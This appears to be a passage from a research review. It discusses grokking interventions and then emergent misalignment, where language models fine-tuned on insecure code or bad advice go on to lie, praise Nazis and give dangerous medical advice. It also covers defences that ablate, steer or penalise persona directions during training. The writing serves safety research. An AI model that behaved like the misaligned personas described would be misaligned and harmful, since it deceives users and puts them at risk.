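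A direct test would change the efficiency of one circuit while keeping the data the same. Varma and colleagues did this in a simulation that combined two fixed tables of answers and trained only their strengths. Test loss never fell when they made the generalising table less efficient, and the delay disappeared when they let the network learn both tables at the same speed. The simulation shows that their proposed mechanism can produce grokking, but not that real networks work this way. In a real network, researchers could apply stronger weight decay to the frequencies the adding circuit uses than to everything else. If efficiency drives grokking, the critical dataset size should rise.

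The StableMax experiments also limit the theory. They used no weight decay, so it could not have favoured the more efficient circuit. Efficiency might still matter. Prieto and colleagues cite proofs that, in some networks, gradient descent alone keeps increasing the gap between right and wrong logits relative to the weight norm. This would also favour circuits that produce large logits with small weights.

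### Rewarding the right internal structure

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, intervened directly on the internal structure. A one-layer transformer learned addition with 97 numbers, while an extra term in the loss pulled together its internal signals for pairs of numbers in the same group. Some runs grouped pairs by their sum. Others grouped them by their difference, which requires similar periodic features but combines them in the wrong way for addition. A third set grouped pairs at random. All three groupings used the same form of loss, and the random groups were exactly as large as the sum groups.

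| Extra term in the loss | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs | Fastest run (epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 5,500 |
| Groups with the same sum | 22 of 30 | 2,000 |
| Groups with the same difference | 14 of 15 | 12,950 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | None |
| None, but with the norm copied from same-sum runs | 0 of 15 | None |

Howe concludes that the grokking delay is the time it takes to form the right internal structure. The contrast between related and random groups shows that the content of the extra term matters, not just its presence. But the correct grouping made generalisation less reliable, since every ordinary run generalised without it. The correct grouping typically reduced the time to generalise by about 20% at the strongest setting, and usually increased it at weaker settings. The random groups may have failed because the network had to memorise them, and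 their failure would then be weak evidence about what delays an ordinary run.

The last row shows why the norm needs its own control. The same-sum term more than doubled the weight norm, and ordinary training forced to follow the same norms never generalised in the time allowed. When Howe kept the term but held the norm low, all ten runs generalised, typically 8.6 times as fast as normal. The low norm may have contributed to this speed-up, since the results of Truong and colleagues suggest that a low norm speeds up grokking by itself. The experiment can't separate the two effects because it had no runs with a low norm and no same-sum term.

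*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* tested whether a network groks when its internal signals become concentrated in fewer directions. Its overwriting experiment interfered with this concentration while holding the norm constant. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps on average across ten seeds (p = 0.044), although every run eventually generalised. Control runs that only constrained the norm also generalised later than normal, so the constraint may account for part of the delay.

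## Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning: blocking an internal direction during training

The grokking experiments were about when a small network starts to generalise. Researchers have used similar interventions on large language models to study generalisation that is too broad, where a model trained to misbehave in one way starts to misbehave in many others.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that was insecure, though the user had not asked for that. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This effect is called emergent misalignment.

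### What in the data matters

Betley and colleagues used two control datasets. The first paired the same requests with secure code. Models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect. The second kept the insecure answers, but the users asked for them for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on it also answered unrelated questions normally. Since the answers were identical, the insecure code alone cannot explain the misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues suggested that a model can learn, without assuming any bad intentions, to give insecure code to someone who wants it.

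The second control also produced some misbehaviour in a later test. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1, using seven seeds, and again found almost no misbehaviour on the standard questions. But when they worded the questions like the training requests, with a teacher preparing class materials "for legitimate purposes only", 7.1% of answers were misaligned, compared with close to zero for models trained on secure code. In GPT-4o, the control's rate was only 0.3%, so the result depends on the model.

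A low rate on the standard questions can therefore be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 25.0% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code.

### A direction for a harmful character

One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning moves the model's internal signals along a direction that represents a malicious character. The model learned to imitate such characters, among many other kinds of people, from its original training text. Moving the signals along that direction makes insecure code more likely, which lowers the fine-tuning loss, but it also makes the character's other behaviour more likely.

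Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for these directions with a sparse autoencoder. This second network represents each internal signal as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million, each with its own direction. The researchers compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice in various subjects.

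One feature, named "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It grew during fine-tuning on bad answers, and how much it grew perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, which had trained on correct answers in the same subjects. It also grew when only 5% of the training answers were bad, a level at which the tests found no misbehaviour. But this evidence is observational, so the feature could have grown as a side effect without causing the misbehaviour.

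The researchers then intervened on finished models. Adding the toxic-persona direction to the original GPT-4o's signals made it misbehave, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. The researchers limited the strength of these changes so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. The direction can therefore affect behaviour, but it does not account for all the misbehaviour. Adding it increased recommendations of illegal acts but did not increase factual errors, and no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour.

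Neither result shows that a model has to strengthen this direction to become misaligned. Researchers have tested this by removing the direction, adding it, or penalising its growth during fine-tuning.

### Removing the direction

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted directions from the model's signals throughout fine-tuning. If h is the signal at some layer and v is a direction of length 1, the model continues with

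h′ = h − (h · v) v

If v = (1, 0), the signals (3, 2) and (5, 2) both become (0, 2). Later layers receive the same signal in both cases, so the loss is the same and the gradient does not push earlier layers to strengthen the component along v. After fine-tuning, the researchers stop removing this component and use the model normally.

According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), blocking internal directions during training reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models tested, which had 24 and 32 billion parameters. The method requires someone to interpret the directions in each new model.

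*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar experiment with controls. Removing a small set of persona directions during fine-tuning kept misalignment at zero, while removing matched random directions left it close to its usual level. The persona directions overlapped with a direction for the model's normal assistant character (a cosine of 0.565), so removing them might have worked by disturbing that character. But misalignment stayed at 0.0% when the researchers first excluded the overlap.

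They also checked whether the model was just learning more slowly. They measured misalignment a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the single pass over the data, and again at the end. A model that was only learning more slowly should have become misaligned late in training or given incoherent answers, and this model did neither.

Removing the directions from an already misaligned model as it wrote its answers only partly reduced the misalignment. The finished model may have had other ways to express what it had learned, or this version of the intervention may have been weaker. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

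### Why supplying the direction can prevent learning it

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed the opposite intervention in 2025, adding the harmful direction during fine-tuning. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) studied how this works in *Shifting the Gradient*. To find the direction for "evil", they averaged a model's internal signals over evil answers and subtracted the average over answers that were not evil. During fine-tuning, they added the result, v, at one layer for every token:

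h′ = h + εv

where ε sets the strength. They removed the vector once fine-tuning had finished.

In the induction-head experiments, clamping one part of the circuit helped the network learn the others. Here the aim is to stop the model from learning the part that is supplied. A model with one adjustable number shows how this can work. Let a be how strongly the model produces the direction by itself and s the amount supplied, and suppose that the training data fit best when the total is 1:

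L = (1 − a − s)² / 2

The downhill push on a is 1 − a − s. If a starts at 0 and training continues until the push reaches zero, the results are as follows.

| Amount supplied (s) | Loss at the start | First push on a | Final a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |

With s = 1, the supplied amount of the direction already fits the data, so the model has nothing to learn. With s = 2, the supplied amount is too large, so the model learns to counteract it. Once the supply is removed, the model has less of the direction than before training.

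Grant and colleagues found signs of the same process in Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, as it trained on evil answers. At the start of training, the gradient pushed the model's signals towards "evil" without the added vector, and away from "evil" with it. The finished model's signals pointed less towards "evil" than the original model's.

They asked questions designed to bring out the trait and scored the answers from 0 to 100. The two control scores are calculated from the shares of the trait that remained.

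| Vector added during fine-tuning | "Evil" score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7 |
| Random, same length as "evil" at ε = 2 | About 90 |
| "Sycophantic", same length as "evil" at ε = 2 | About 87 |
| "Evil", ε = 1 | 63.3 |
| "Evil", ε = 2 | 33.3 |
| "Evil", ε = 9 | 2.8 |

The random vector shows that a disturbance of this size is not enough to stop the model from learning the trait. But a random direction among thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to any direction that training might favour. The gradient along it was already close to zero, so there was little training pressure for the vector to reverse. The sycophancy vector is a harder test because it represents a real trait.

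In a further experiment, Grant and colleagues edited the gradient at every layer, rather than the signals, during one pass through the data. When they forced the gradient's component along the "evil" direction to push away from the trait, the score was 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they forced it to push towards the trait, even harmless training data produced a score of 97.7. Forcing the component along a random direction had almost no effect. These results are strong evidence that the direction of the push matters, although forcing it towards "evil" also made the answers much less coherent.

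However, deleting that component from the gradient hardly helped, and the score was still 89.6. The model can evidently learn the trait without a direct push along this direction. Projecting a direction out of the signals does more than deleting it from the gradient, because it also prevents later layers from using the direction during training. Deleting the component while also adding the vector raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2. Most of the protection remained, so reversing the push is only part of how the method works.

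### Does the model still learn its task?

A defence could reduce misbehaviour by making the model learn less of everything. Grant and colleagues tested this by training a model on evil answers written entirely in capital letters. Using the vector lowered the finished model's "evil" score from 91.9 to 37.5, but it also roughly halved a harmless habit, cutting the share of text in capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%.

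Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured broad and narrow misbehaviour separately. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four kinds of bad answers, with and without an added "evil" vector. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from one run per condition.

| Training data | Broad, normal | Broad, vector added | Narrow, normal | Narrow, vector added |
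|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

With insecure code, blocking the "evil" direction removed nearly all of the broad misbehaviour, though there was little to begin with, and the model learned the narrow task as well as before. With the other datasets, blocking it also made the model learn much less of the narrow task. This is unsurprising, because those tasks consist of giving harmful advice, which the "evil" direction may help with.

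The vector did not prevent ordinary learning on harmless data. Models with it learned altered rules of arithmetic about as well as normal models, and scored 48.8% on questions in Faroese, compared with 41.6% for normal models. But the vector interfered with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Normal training raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, while training with the vector left accuracy at 66.0% at a low strength and reduced it to 38.3% at a higher one.

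A fairer test of the medical result would compare models that had learned the narrow task equally well. Researchers could stop normal training when narrow misbehaviour reached 29.7% and then measure broad misbehaviour. If it was also close to 0.2%, adding the vector would have no advantage over a shorter run. This comparison matters because *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* proposes stopping early as a defence.

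### Penalising growth in chosen features

The best evidence that researchers can block broad misbehaviour without blocking the narrow task comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*. Their method penalises a small set of features only when they move in the direction linked to misalignment. For features that grow in misaligned models, the new loss is

loss = usual loss + λ Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

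where z is a feature's current activity and z₀ its activity in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The penalty is averaged over the tokens of the training answers. If a feature was at 0.5 in the original and is now at 0.8, it adds 0.3² = 0.09 before multiplying by λ. If it is now at 0.3, it adds nothing. For features that shrink in misaligned models, the penalty works the other way round.

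Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the features using the two earlier kinds of evidence. They first found features that changed during misaligned fine-tuning, then selected 20 of them that could produce misbehaviour in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice, with three seeds per setting. Without the penalty, 40% of answers to a separate set of general prompts were misaligned. With λ = 1,000 this fell to 21%, and the model still gave bad financial advice about as often as before. With λ = 100,000 it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. When they froze the layers after the penalised one, the penalty reduced misalignment from 38% to 3%, with little added incoherence and no loss on the narrow task.

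The choice of features mattered. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 that had grown or shrunk most reduced it only partly. The size of a feature's change during fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the feature causes the behaviour.

The features found with financial advice also worked in other subjects. Across six training domains with two seeds each, a penalty of intermediate strength reduced broad misalignment by 93%, while performance on the narrow tasks fell by about 4% in relative terms. Weaker learning of those tasks therefore probably does not explain most of the effect. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found substantial reductions in two other models. The penalty balanced safety and task performance better than adding a harmful direction during training did.

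### Learning the behaviour another way

All of these results came from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer with the penalty still on, misalignment gradually returned, even when the penalty was strong.

They first tested whether misalignment returned because changes to the layers after the penalised one bypassed the penalty. It still returned when they froze those layers. Then, in a model where it had returned, they replaced the signal at the penalised layer with the original model's signal as the model wrote each token. This eliminated the misalignment, so its source had to be at that layer or earlier.

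A new search of the same layer found other features that could produce misbehaviour. Penalising these along with the first set kept misalignment lower during longer training. The model had probably learned to use directions the first penalty did not cover. Similarly, a model in the HAPAX study learned to copy with a different attention pattern when researchers penalised the usual one. The original 20 features are therefore important in producing broad misbehaviour, but not necessary for it.

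### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that training favours general misalignment because it is a more efficient and more stable solution. In Kaczér and colleagues' summary of the work, a model needs a smaller change to its weights to become generally misaligned than to become misaligned in only one subject. This resembles the efficiency explanation of grokking, in which training favours the circuit that achieves more with smaller weights.

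A narrow solution is possible if training also penalises departures from the original model's predictions. But Kaczér and colleagues report from the same work that misalignment soon spreads to other subjects when training continues without the penalty. This is good evidence that the narrow solution is less stable than the broad one. It also means a defence may have to stay on for as long as the model trains on the bad data.

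Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether a different learning-rate schedule would lead to a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using schedules that lowered the rate once or repeatedly raised and lowered it. None produced a clearly better-behaved model with a similar or lower training loss, and apparent differences shrank as they tested the models on more questions. In most experiments, broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They tried only a few types of schedule, so a narrow solution may still be reachable some other way.

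### How much depends on the model and the data

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested 12 open models for emergent misalignment and found that only two developed it consistently across seeds. Larger models were more susceptible. The single runs in Kaczér and colleagues' table can show large effects, but not how much results vary between seeds.

Small details of the data also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length caused most of the almost immediate reversal of misalignment that a few good examples had seemed to produce. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models became misaligned again. They also found no internal signal that consistently predicted when misalignment would begin, which limits how far Wang and colleagues' early warning from the toxic-persona feature may generalise.

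Evidence conflicts on whether different misaligned models use the same internal mechanism. Soligo and colleagues had earlier found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three of the five attention heads that contributed most to such a direction were in the same places in every fine-tuned model. But in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), one misalignment direction did not transfer. Removing it from the model it came from, which was trained on bad medical advice, made that model behave better, but removing it from a copy trained on insecure code made the copy behave worse.

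Results also vary with how misbehaviour is measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the reported rate can change substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same answers, and that the usual score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The benchmark it introduces pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one and measures ability, coherence and refusals as well as misbehaviour. Tests of models trained with a direction blocked or supplied should also include questions worded like the training data, because Dubiński and colleagues found that such questions revealed misbehaviour the standard ones had missed.
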